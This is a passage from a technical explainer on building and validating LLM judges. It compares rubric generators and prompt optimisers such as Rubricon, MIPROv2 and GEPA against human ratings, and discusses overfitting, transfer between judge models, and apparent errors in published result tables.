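**Add.** The model looks for gaps in the rubric in four ways. It takes useful items from the four rejected rubrics and checks that the rubric covers every explicit requirement in the prompt. It then writes deliberately bad answers and, in a separate call, looks for faults that the rubric would miss. Finally, it writes an answer that meets every item and, in another call, looks for anything still missing.

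In the **prune** stage, the software removes any item with an edge below −0.10 and any item that a language model flags as easy for a weak or evasive answer to pass. The add and prune stages then run a second time.

To test the generated rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models answer each prompt. GPT-5 mini scored the answers with the generated rubric and with one written by experts, and they calculated Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. Averaged over four benchmarks, ρ was 0.359 for a typical first draft and 0.364 for the draft with the highest edge, so choosing between drafts barely helped. Borrowing items and checking the prompt's requirements didn't help on average either. The two steps that generate test answers raised ρ to 0.395, pruning raised it to 0.408, and the second round raised it to 0.428.

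The next table compares Rubricon with other methods, all of which Tkachenko and colleagues ran themselves. The coding agent is OpenAI's Codex, which could write the rubric in any way. The last column shows accuracy on the human preferences in RubricBench.

| Method | ProfBench (ρ) | ACE (ρ) | PRBench (ρ) | HealthBench (ρ) | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5% |
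| Coding agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 59.3% |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7% |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 59.8% |

Rubricon had the highest correlation on every benchmark, but its average lead over RRD was only 0.035. The ProfBench result comes from 28 tasks and has a standard error of 0.083. OpenRubrics was at a disadvantage because it uses a much smaller model and takes only the prompt as input.

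The lead on preferences is too small to be meaningful, given a standard error of 1.9 points. The figure also excludes pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less, which were about half of all pairs for Rubricon. Deciding those pairs by coin flip would put overall accuracy at about 55.0% for Rubricon and about 54.6% for OpenRubrics, which excluded fewer pairs.

Refining a rubric this way takes a lot of computation. Scoring the first five drafts alone takes about 2,500 checks per prompt (5 rubrics × 20.6 items × 8 answers × 3 checks). That can be worthwhile for a benchmark or a training set, where one rubric grades many answers, but the web shop would use each refined rubric to grade only one description.

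### Is the stronger model's answer better?

Rubricon and RRD both assume that the stronger model's answer is better. Tkachenko and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee this for every answer, but think a careful choice of models makes exceptions unlikely. With GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, the assumption is reasonable for whole answers but much less safe for single items. The edge measures what GPT-5.1 does more often than Llama, including habits unrelated to quality. If GPT-5.1 uses more headings, an item that rewards headings gets a positive edge. If it writes too much, an item that rewards brevity looks misleading, as in the travel mug example. RubricBench has many pairs in which the longer, neater answer is worse, which may be one reason neither method does well there.

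Eight sample answers are also too few for a threshold of −0.10. If half of all answers pass an item regardless of which model wrote them, the item's edge will still fall below −0.10 about 38% of the time, even with perfectly consistent checks. An item that 70% of GPT-5.1's answers and 50% of Llama's would pass still has an 18% chance of removal. More samples would fix this problem, but not one caused by a real difference in the models' habits.

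An example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows both the value and the risk of pruning. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts and has severe throat swelling. The add stage produced an item that penalises stating the diagnosis with certainty, which lowered the score of a good answer that plainly identified anaphylaxis. Together, this item and the other additions lowered ρ from 0.613 to 0.420. Pruning removed it and six other items, and ρ rose to 0.925, though a correlation over eight answers can vary widely.

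But pruning also removed an item against advice that could increase the danger, such as telling the friend to exercise. The researchers argue that future models are unlikely to make such mistakes. Removing the item makes sense for ranking good models, but for a team that needs to catch a rare dangerous answer, an item that almost every answer passes may be the most important one.

A more direct test of the assumption would be to show people pairs of answers from the two models, without saying which model wrote which, and count how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. If they often prefer the weaker model's answer for a particular kind of prompt, the assumption isn't safe for those prompts. Other methods avoid the assumption by editing a rubric wherever several LLM judges disagree.

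### Three targets called human alignment

Papers on generated checklists often report "alignment with humans", but they measure different things:

| Target | Typical measure | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The text of human rubrics | Share of human items that the generated list contains | Wrong weights or signs |
| Scores under human rubrics | Correlation between scores from the two rubrics | Faults in the human rubric |
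| Human preferences | How often the higher-scoring answer is the one people chose | Right verdicts for the wrong reasons |

RubricBench's recall belongs in the first row. Rubricon's correlations belong in the second, along with those from *GenRubric* (2026), which compares rankings under generated and expert rubrics for 700 prompts. The accuracy figures for OpenRubrics, SVR and RRD belong in the third.

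A method can improve on one target and get worse on another. Dhole and Agichtein trained Qwen3-14B with a reward based partly on how closely its items resembled the physicians'. The overlap in wording increased, but the correlation between the scores fell from 0.426 to 0.331. In the Rubricon comparison, OpenRubrics was within about a point of RRD on preferences, but its correlation with the physicians' rubrics on HealthBench was a third as high. SVR and the human rubrics were almost equally accurate on RubricBench, but on 26.8% of the pairs one was right and the other was wrong.

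*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of evidence separately for financial research. Experts write general guidance once, then one model researches the correct figures for each checklist and a model from another company checks them. The resulting rubrics contained the expert rubrics' expected values more often than any competing method's did, but only equalled the best competitor at matching the experts' scores. Analysts also preferred these rubrics in a blind review, which judged the rubrics rather than the answers they grade.

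Human rubrics are also an imperfect standard. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because they found vague items and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision in the expert rubrics. In HealthBench, physicians wrote both the rubrics and the sample answers, yet the answers averaged only 0.366 in Dhole and Agichtein's test. Either the physicians' answers leave out a lot that matters, or their rubrics require more than a good answer needs.

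The web shop has votes but no expert checklists, so it can test its checklists only against human preferences. But each vote is about a different product, so the checklist scores would be based on different criteria, as they were with DnA-Eval. The shop would first have to generate a second description for some of the products and ask its graders which of the two they prefer.

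## Fitting the judge's prompt to human labels

The web shop can also use its 80 votes to choose the judge's prompt. Instead of writing one prompt and checking how well its scores match the votes, a developer can try many prompts and keep the one that matches best. The human labels become training data, and agreement with them becomes the quantity to maximise:

P* = argmax (1/N) Σ g(f(P, xᵢ), yᵢ)

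Here xᵢ is an output such as a product description, yᵢ is its human label, f(P, xᵢ) is the judge's score when it uses prompt P, and g measures how well the score fits the label. A prompt optimiser is an algorithm that carries out this search. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works with proprietary models.

### What counts as a good fit

The choice of g affects which prompt wins. Suppose people rate five descriptions 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and three prompts lead the judge to give these scores:

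| Prompt | Judge's scores | Exact matches | Average distance | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 6, 5, 8, 7, 9 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A scores best on exact match, even though it ranks the best description last, because exact match treats an error of eight points the same as an error of one. B scores best on average distance, as it is never off by more than a point. C scores best on rank correlation because it gets the order right, although its scores are always four points too low. C would suit a shop that publishes the better half of its descriptions, but not one that publishes everything scored above 6.

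Exact-match rates can also mislead when the labels are lopsided. If 90% of the votes are thumbs-up, a prompt that makes the judge approve everything gets 90% exact matches but a Cohen's κ of 0. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with five possible answers whose starting prompt had a κ of only 0.20, because the judge gave the most common answer in place of the rarer ones.

Rank correlation is awkward to optimise because it is calculated over a whole set of items, and many optimisers need a score for each item. Researchers therefore often optimise one measure and report another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the optimiser maximises 1 − |judge's score − physician's score| / (maximum score), but the main measure of success is how often the judge's score falls within a set margin of the physician's, such as one point on a scale from 0 to 5.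 AutoMetrics selects examples by distance, although Ryan and colleagues evaluate the result by τ. AutoMetrics also rescales each metric's scores before combining them, so C's harshness would not matter at that step, but selecting by distance would still reject C.

### Choosing examples

The simplest search changes the rated examples in the prompt but not the instructions. AutoMetrics sorts the rated items into fifths by rating and works out how many examples from each fifth will fit in the judge's context window. It then draws five random sets of examples, runs the judge on the training data with each set, and keeps the set whose scores are closest on average to the human labels. For the 57 product descriptions in the training set, this takes 285 calls to the judge.

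One example it chose for chatbot helpfulness is a request for a simple explanation of semi-definite programming, a branch of mathematics. The reply only asks for help using a computer, and it scores 0. An example like this shows the judge what the bottom of the scale looks like without defining it.

Quintiles spread the examples across the scale when the ratings vary. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, they mostly reproduce the mix of votes that the shop collected. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested example sets on two collections of questions about videos and found that this mix can matter a lot. When a quarter or half of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. With a set skewed toward acceptance, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers in one collection and 83.0% in the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than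 people did. A skew toward rejection had no such effect. A shop with mostly thumbs-up votes should therefore probably balance its examples rather than copy the proportions in its votes.

### MIPROv2

Examples show what people preferred, but they don't state a rule. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which searches for instructions and examples together. AutoMetrics uses a later version, MIPROv2, from the DSPy library. For a judge, the method works like this:

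1. The judge scores items from the training set. If a score is close enough to the human label, the software saves the item, along with the judge's reasoning and score, as a possible demonstration.
2. A language model proposes several sets of instructions. It can draw on a summary of the data, a description of the program, some of the demonstrations, and earlier instructions with their scores.
3. The software tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small random batches. From time to time it runs the most promising combinations on the full training set, and it returns the best of those.

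The last step uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which combinations of instructions and demonstrations are worth trying next. With ten sets of each, testing all 100 combinations on 57 descriptions would take 5,700 calls. Thirty trials on batches of 20 descriptions take 600 calls, plus those for a few runs on the full set.

The first step favours easy cases. An item can become a demonstration only if the judge already scores it about right, so the method leaves out the items on which the judge and the human raters disagree most.

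The instructions can also be quite generic. In one of Ryan and colleagues' MIPROv2 prompts, the judge has to check a chatbot's reply for accuracy, relevance, clarity and missing details, then balance these in a score. A model could have written these instructions without seeing any ratings. The prompt also has eight examples, which probably carry more of the information from the human labels. That would fit the results with Qwen3-32B as the judge, where example selection alone reached a higher average τ (0.323) than MIPROv2 (0.287).

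### GEPA

MIPRO's search can find that a set of instructions works badly, but it can't rewrite them, because it chooses from a fixed list. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites the prompt after examining individual mistakes. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the labelled data into a feedback set and a selection set, and then repeat these steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, and the judge uses it to score a small batch from the feedback set.
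2. A feedback function returns a number for each item and an explanation in words. It might report that the judge approved a description that a person rejected for quoting a complaint about leaks.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the judge's reasoning and the feedback, works out what caused the errors, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The judge scores the same batch again. If the average result improves, the new prompt joins the pool and the judge uses it to score the whole selection set.

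When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

A person can provide the explanation in step 2. The shop has only votes, with no explanations, so its feedback function could report that someone rejected a description, but the language model would have to guess why.

GEPA doesn't always rewrite the prompt with the best average. Suppose three prompts give these results on four descriptions in the selection set:

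| Prompt | Mug | Sunscreen | Lamp | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every description and better on two. It keeps A and B, which form a Pareto set because each beats the other on at least one description. A is best or tied for best on three descriptions and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. An optimiser that always rewrote the best prompt would never return to B, even though only B handles the backpack correctly.

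Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on tasks such as mathematics and question answering. Their gains on these tasks aren't evidence that GEPA makes a judge agree with people, so that evidence has to come from other studies.

### Results with judges

Lu and colleagues at LinkedIn compared GEPA with TextGrad and their own optimiser, SPEAR, on human labels. SPEAR is an agent that can write and run Python code to analyse the judge's errors, for example by counting which categories it confuses. TextGrad rewrites prompts using a language model's written criticism. The judges check an assistant that collects hiring requirements from recruiters, and each check has 94 training items and 130 validation items. The table gives average κ over seven runs.

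| Optimiser | Unsound inferences | Employment type | Job location |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 0.640 | −0.047 | 0.159 |
| GEPA | 0.873 | 0.461 | 0.260 |
| SPEAR | 0.900 | 0.562 | 0.483 |

The starting prompt for job location had a κ of 0.035, so all three optimisers improved it. SPEAR's lead there seems to come largely from its use of Python, because removing Python lowered κ by 0.35 in a single-run test. TextGrad rewrote its prompts with a weaker model than the others used, but it did no better on job location in a single run with their model (−0.057).

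Results also varied a lot between runs. One SPEAR run reached 0.76 on job location, slightly above the human ceiling of 0.74, but the average was 0.483. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the validation data that the optimisers used to choose their prompts.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results with GEPA. "GPA" here stands for goal, plan and action. The paper's judges look for errors in records of what AI agents did, and human experts had already marked the errors in those records. On 59 test records, GEPA raised the share of logical errors that the judge caught from 57.9% to 88.8%, and the share of planning errors from 33.3% to 76.2%. With instructions written by hand, the judge caught 83.6% of logical errors and 52.4% of planning errors.

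These gains call for caution for three reasons. The test records contain only 14 planning errors. The comparison also ignores false alarms, so a judge that reported every error it could would score 100%. Most importantly, another language model decided whether each judge had caught an error, and this meta-judge was stricter than people. For the same prompts on errors in tool calls, the meta-judge credited the judge with catching 78.6%, while human reviewers credited the judge with 96.9%. Jia and colleagues used the same meta-judge for every prompt to keep the comparison fair, but a new prompt could still score higher without catching more errors if its explanations were easier for the meta-judge to match with the marked errors.

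They also used another optimiser to make the judge's scores more consistent across repeated gradings of the same record. For plan quality, Krippendorff's α between runs rose from 0.628 to 0.814. This objective doesn't measure agreement with humans, since a judge that gave every plan the same score would be perfectly consistent.

### Keeping a prompt up to date

A prompt that fits today's ratings may stop working when the outputs change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German and English e-commerce chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each run, a judge scored 500 conversation turns in order. The study measured how far, on average, the judge's scores were from the mean of the three human ratings for each turn.

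The starting prompt came from the G-Eval procedure. An optimiser updated it after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the ratings available so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores. They tested five optimisers, alone and in combination, including GEPA and these three:

- Rubric Synthesis, in which a stronger model writes 12 alternative rubrics and the software keeps the best of those and the current one.
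- SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser that adds a rule or changes the examples at each step.
- TPE, which chooses examples with the same search method as MIPRO.

The table shows how much optimising the original prompt reduced the judge's error on one of the three types of stream. Each figure is the median of three runs, and a negative figure means the error increased.

| Judge | Optimiser | Before the change | Just after | End of run |
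|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rubric Synthesis | 54.3% | −8.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA, then TPE | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Rubric Synthesis | 52.4% | 0.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4 | SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4 | TPE | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Rubrics that had halved the error lost all or nearly all of their advantage when the scores changed. Example selection with Gemma 4 helped less at first, but the change barely affected it. Kleinkop and colleagues think the optimisers may have specialised in the earlier ratings, though they say the experiment doesn't prove that overfitting was the cause.

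Updating the prompt as soon as recent errors grew too large worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. With GPT-5.4-nano, it lowered the average error over the whole run from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for a larger version of Rubric Synthesis. The experiment supplied a human rating immediately after every turn, whereas a real shop would get far fewer ratings, and often late.

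No optimiser was best for both judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. Of the 23 configurations that the researchers first compared on cost and error, only two, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, offered an efficient trade-off for both judges.

### Overfitting with few labels

A prompt overfits when it matches the labels used to build it more closely than it matches new ones. In one test, Lu and colleagues used half of their validation data to choose prompts and the other half to test them. On employment type, SPEAR had a higher κ than GEPA on the half used to choose prompts, at 0.820, but a lower one on the test half, at 0.377 compared with GEPA's 0.691.

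More labels don't always prevent overfitting. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their source data and repeatedly revised a prompt for DeepSeek until its scores fitted the labels better. DeepSeek's weighted κ was 0.555 on those texts but only 0.350 on another 108.

When a prompt is chosen because it scored best among many, its score is partly luck, and the same is true of metrics. Suppose the shop uses 56 of its votes to write 15 candidate prompts and the other 24 to choose between them. If every prompt is right 70% of the time and the prompts make independent errors, the winner will still match about 85% of the 24 votes on average. The shop would need a separate test set to estimate the winner's true accuracy.

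Results from a very small test set are also weak evidence. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put labelled examples in a judge's prompt, using 20 annotated items for training and 10 for evaluation. The judge's alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Since every score was 0, 0.5 or 1, that gain amounts to correcting about one half-point error for each quality the judge graded.

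The held-out votes also need to differ from the training votes in whatever the prompt may have overfitted to. If the shop's grader dislikes exclamation marks, an optimiser may add a rule against them. That rule will keep working on new descriptions as long as the same person grades them, so only someone else's votes can show that it reflects a personal habit. Similarly, if the prompt makes the judge lenient because most of the training votes were thumbs-up, it will do well on any test set with the same proportion. To expose this, the shop would need a test set with a different mix of good and bad descriptions, such as one collected after a change to the software that writes them.

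Limiting the length of the prompt may reduce overfitting. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such a limit when optimising the instructions a model follows to write rubrics for sections of academic papers. The limit forced the optimiser to combine criteria instead of adding a new one for each mistake. Over seven rounds, results on five validation papers roughly followed those on eight training papers, but 13 papers are too few to show that the limit was the reason.

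### Moving a prompt to another judge

Developers often want to switch to a newer or cheaper judge without starting again. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model performed worse when another model ran them, though they give no figures. They recommend rebuilding the metrics for each new model. Li and colleagues found that their rubrics for paper sections worked with two strong judges. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, scored the human experts' sections 1.35 points higher than its own on the validation papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored them 1.79 points higher.

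These findings can both be true, because a borrowed rubric may be better than no rubric but worse than one made for the new judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) shows this with human preferences between images. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with rubrics from GPT-5, and 79.2% with its own.

The judge also had a different task in each study. Li and colleagues used no human ratings; they assumed that the expert's text was better and measured the gap between its score and the score of the model's text. A judge that scores every text one point lower will produce the same gap. Ryan and colleagues measured how well a metric ranked outputs that people had rated. Those outputs are often similar in quality, so small differences between judges matter more.

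How well a metric works with a new judge may also depend on what is transferred. A written criterion such as "the introduction doesn't summarise the whole paper" describes the text, so any capable model can apply it. AutoMetrics also includes examples selected to bring one model's scores closer to the human labels, and weights fitted to that model's scores. Another model may make different errors and use the scale differently. The criteria in Sun and colleagues' bank are written in words, and the bank worked with all five judges they tried, which fits this explanation.

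The new judge also has to be capable enough. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human originals even with the optimised rubrics. In the faithfulness study, by contrast, the prompt tuned for DeepSeek worked much better with Kimi K3, whose weighted κ was 0.712 on the tuning texts and 0.711 on the new ones. A stronger judge can therefore do better than the judge a prompt was tuned for.

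Rubrics may also transfer better between similar models. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and then gave the rubrics to other judges. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, they raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 22.7 points over rubrics from an untrained prompt. With OLMo-3-7B, which comes from a different family, the gain was only 3.4 points. Transfer also depends on the optimiser. Lu and colleagues moved prompts to other models in six tests. SPEAR's prompts kept some of their gains in all six, while GEPA's and TextGrad's each did so in four.

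Some evidence that an optimised prompt transfers between judge models is weaker than it looks. *GrowLoop* (2026) reports that one optimised rubric agreed with experts 86.0% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.6, but it measured agreement on the items used to develop the rubric. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), prompts from GEPA raised the κ between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.00 to 0.745. This shows that the two models interpreted the prompt more similarly, but they could still be making the same mistakes.

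An experiment could separate these explanations by moving the criteria, the examples and the weights to a new judge one at a time and comparing each version's scores with the same held-out human ratings. If the criteria still help the new judge agree with those ratings but the examples don't, a team that changes models could keep its rubric and replace only the examples.

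## Eight generators compared on the same human ratings

The web shop could use its 80 votes to find criteria, write level rubrics, choose examples or optimise a prompt. Studies of single methods can't show which use is best, because they use different judges and ratings. In an appendix to the December 2025 AutoMetrics paper, Ryan and colleagues compared eight generators on the same human ratings.

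### The generators and the tasks

Five of the generators take few resources to build: Python code, G-Eval, Single Criterion, and two versions of the level rubric. The general-purpose judge applies the rubric in the "DSPy rubric" version, and M-Prometheus 14B applies it in the "Prometheus rubric" version. The other three take more resources to build: a small fine-tuned model, a judge prompt with selected examples (called Examples), and a judge prompt optimised by MIPROv2.

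The results table has 31 rows, each for one kind of human rating. The 22 in-distribution rows cover these tasks:

- news summaries, rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance
- notes on medical consultations, with measures of errors, omissions, the two combined, and a time in seconds
- simplified sentences from two datasets, one with an overall score and one with ratings for fluency, meaning and simplicity
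- chatbot replies from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, each rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity

The nine out-of-distribution rows cover EvalGen's product descriptions and medical summaries, accepted or rejected code edits, and two kinds of work that people did with an AI agent (planning travel and working with tables of data). For both kinds of work, people rated the agent, its communication and the result.

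Each generator ran five times per row, always with the same training and validation items. Qwen3-32B was the judge for the full table, and GPT-4o mini was the judge for a shorter 12-row table. The next table shows average Kendall's τ with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The first column of averages is from the paper, and the other two average the paper's rows separately by task type.

| Generator | Rows | All rows | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
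|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 31 | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| MIPROv2 | 31 | 0.287 | 0.268 | 0.333 |
| Single Criterion | 31 | 0.281 | 0.251 | 0.357 |
| Prometheus rubric | 21 | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| DSPy rubric | 31 | 0.263 | 0.234 | 0.332 |
| G-Eval | 31 | 0.206 | 0.161 | 0.316 |
| Code | 31 | 0.159 | 0.121 | 0.252 |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.241 |

For instance, the 22 in-distribution values for Examples average 0.314 (6.907 / 22), and its other nine values average 0.346 (3.116 / 9). All 31 values average 0.323 (10.023 / 31), which matches the average in the paper.

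### A clear order on one side only

On the in-distribution tasks, choosing examples or optimising the prompt usually works best. One of these two methods comes first, or they tie for first, in 20 of the 22 rows. On the out-of-distribution tasks, six generators each come first in at least one of the nine rows, and Single Criterion has the highest average.

Its lead there is too small to mean anything. The paper gives a 95% interval for each row, based on the five runs. If the rows' errors are independent, the interval for an average of m rows extends this far on either side:

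√(Σ hᵢ²) / m

Here hᵢ is the half-width of the interval for row i. On the out-of-distribution rows, Single Criterion leads Examples by 0.010, with an uncertainty of about ±0.07. On the in-distribution rows, Examples leads Single Criterion by 0.063, with an uncertainty of about ±0.01, so run-to-run noise can't explain that lead.

The out-of-distribution average also almost certainly contains an error. The rows for EvalGen's product descriptions and medical summaries are identical for all eight generators, down to the last digit of every interval. These are different datasets with different numbers of items, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The two rows also match in the GPT-4o mini table, and the version Ryan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 repeats both tables unchanged. It isn't clear which dataset the numbers belong to.

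Counting the duplicated EvalGen row only once changes the order. Examples then averages 0.371 on the out-of-distribution tasks, Single Criterion 0.358 and MIPROv2 0.348. Examples benefits because that row is its worst result relative to Single Criterion (0.145 against 0.343).

Most generators agree better with human ratings on tasks that have no purpose-built metric because of the three ratings of table work, where Single Criterion averages 0.565. Without those rows, and with EvalGen counted once, the out-of-distribution averages are 0.234 for Single Criterion, 0.232 for Examples and 0.231 for MIPROv2.

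### Results for each kind of task

The next table groups the same results more finely, with one copy of the EvalGen row. It leaves out the two generators with missing rows.

| Task | Rows | Examples | MIPROv2 | Single Criterion | DSPy rubric | G-Eval | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 4 | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.158 | 0.107 | 0.084 |
| Clinical notes | 4 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.151 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
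| Simplification | 4 | 0.504 | 0.520 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.176 |
| Chatbot replies | 10 | 0.331 | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.160 | 0.116 |
| EvalGen | 1 | 0.145 | 0.216 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.262 |
| Code edits | 1 | 0.091 | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.088 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Travel planning | 3 | 0.307 | 0.263 | 0.237 | 0.239 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Table work | 3 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.526 | 0.481 | 0.326 |

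Chatbot replies make up almost a third of the full table, and Examples has its largest lead over MIPROv2 on them. If each of the eight kinds of task counted equally, Examples would average 0.297, Single Criterion 0.289 and MIPROv2 0.288. So the ranking at the top depends a good deal on how many chatbot ratings the researchers included.

The EvalGen row is the most relevant to the web shop, whichever of the two datasets it came from, because both have good-or-bad grades and about 100 items or fewer. Examples did worse on this row than every other generator, including code, and came last again with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It also did worse than Single Criterion on code edits, the other task with yes/no labels, possibly because a vote carries little information about any one example. A travel plan rated 2 out of 5 shows the judge where the lower part of the scale lies, but a thumbs-down doesn't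 show whether a description was dreadful or only slightly too long. Single Criterion doesn't need that information because it only compares the good group with the bad one.

Two datasets are too few to establish this, and the code edits differ from product descriptions in many other ways. But it gives the shop a reason to try Single Criterion first, even though Examples has the better overall average.

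The methods also require different amounts of computation. For each description, Examples takes one call with a long prompt, while ten Single Criterion metrics take ten calls with short prompts.

### Why code does well on verbosity

Generated code is one of the weakest methods overall, but it beats most of the others on two of the chatbot ratings, verbosity and complexity. These are the averages over the four relevant rows:

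| Generator | Verbosity and complexity | Other 18 in-distribution rows |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.349 | 0.306 |
| Code | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| DSPy rubric | 0.193 | 0.244 |
| Single Criterion | 0.161 | 0.271 |
| G-Eval | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.086 | 0.308 |

Code can approximate these ratings by counting words or long sentences. It has nothing comparable to count for correctness, where its τ was 0.068 on HelpSteer and 0.052 on HelpSteer2.

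Examples still did better than code on verbosity, with 0.406 on HelpSteer and 0.432 on HelpSteer2. Verbosity is unusual because a high score isn't praise. Examples that pair long replies with high scores and short replies with low scores can show a judge which way the scale runs. Without them, the judge may treat conciseness as good and give long replies low scores.

Something like this probably happened to MIPROv2, whose τ for verbosity on HelpSteer2 was 0.081 ± 0.315. If all five runs had given a τ of zero or more, the 95% interval around that mean could have been at most ±0.225, with four runs at zero and one at 0.405. At least one run must therefore have given a negative τ, meaning that it tended to rank less verbose replies higher. The MIPROv2 prompt that the paper prints for chatbot helpfulness includes an instruction to check that a reply avoids verbosity. That makes sense for helpfulness,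 but a similar instruction would reverse a verbosity scale.

These four rows account for all of Examples' in-distribution lead over MIPROv2, which is very slightly ahead on the other 18. A developer who checks that the prompt has the direction of the scale right can therefore expect about the same agreement from either method on tasks like these.

Several other exceptions are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model has the highest τ for ratings of the travel agent, 0.218, but its interval is ±0.246. G-Eval has the highest τ for the travel agent's communication. Single Criterion has the highest τ for the time measure on clinical notes, 0.159. Examples has only 0.057 on that measure, perhaps because the time someone takes depends on many things that aren't in the note.

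### Averages over different rows

On the 21 rows that both methods cover, the DSPy rubric averages 0.287 and the Prometheus rubric 0.276. The paper's averages put Prometheus ahead, 0.276 to 0.263, because the DSPy average covers all 31 rows, including ten for which Prometheus has no results. Those ten are nine of the ten chatbot ratings and the time measure. They are mostly hard, and the DSPy rubric averages 0.211 on them.

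Even that understates the DSPy rubric's lead, because much of the Prometheus average comes from one row. In that row, which covers the results of table work, M-Prometheus reached 0.634 and the general-purpose judge 0.201. Without it, the averages are 0.258 for the Prometheus rubric and 0.291 for the DSPy rubric. The Prometheus rubric is ahead in only six of the 21 shared rows. Ryan and colleagues' default settings include the DSPy rubric and leave out the Prometheus one, which looks like the right choice despite the printed averages.

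Comparisons between the two judges have the same problem. With GPT-4o mini, MIPROv2 comes first at 0.456, and G-Eval reaches 0.411, twice its average with Qwen3-32B. But the GPT-4o mini table leaves out the summaries, clinical notes, chatbot replies and code edits, and agreement on most of those was low. The middle column below gives the Qwen3-32B averages for the 12 rows that appear in both tables.

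| Generator | Qwen3-32B, all its rows | Qwen3-32B, shared rows | GPT-4o mini, shared rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| DSPy rubric | 0.263 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Single Criterion | 0.281 | 0.413 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval | 0.206 | 0.338 | 0.411 |
| Prometheus rubric | 0.276 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Examples | 0.323 | 0.420 | 0.379 |
| Code | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.237 |

About two-thirds of G-Eval's apparent improvement comes from the change of tasks. The remaining gain, from 0.338 to 0.411, is still the largest for any generator. Qwen3-32B may have reasoned at length before scoring, which would leave little uncertainty in the final token for G-Eval's weighting to use, but the tables aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

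Switching from Qwen3-32B to GPT-4o mini changed the model that wrote the code or the Prometheus rubric, but the scorer stayed the same: Python for the code and presumably M-Prometheus for the rubric. Both averages moved by 0.02 or less, which is weak evidence that, for these methods, it mattered little which of the two models did the writing.

Examples is the only judge-based method that got noticeably worse with GPT-4o mini, and a single cell explains the drop. For the agent's communication in table work, its τ is 0.000 ± 0.000, compared with 0.890 when Qwen3-32B was the judge. MIPROv2 has the same entry for communication in travel planning. Five runs are very unlikely to produce a correlation of exactly zero by chance. More likely, the judge gave every item the same score, which makes τ undefined, or the software recorded a failed run as zero. Leaving out both rows for all generators moves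 Examples from sixth place to second, with 0.424, behind MIPROv2 at 0.458 and ahead of Single Criterion and the DSPy rubric, both at 0.418.

### Very small validation sets

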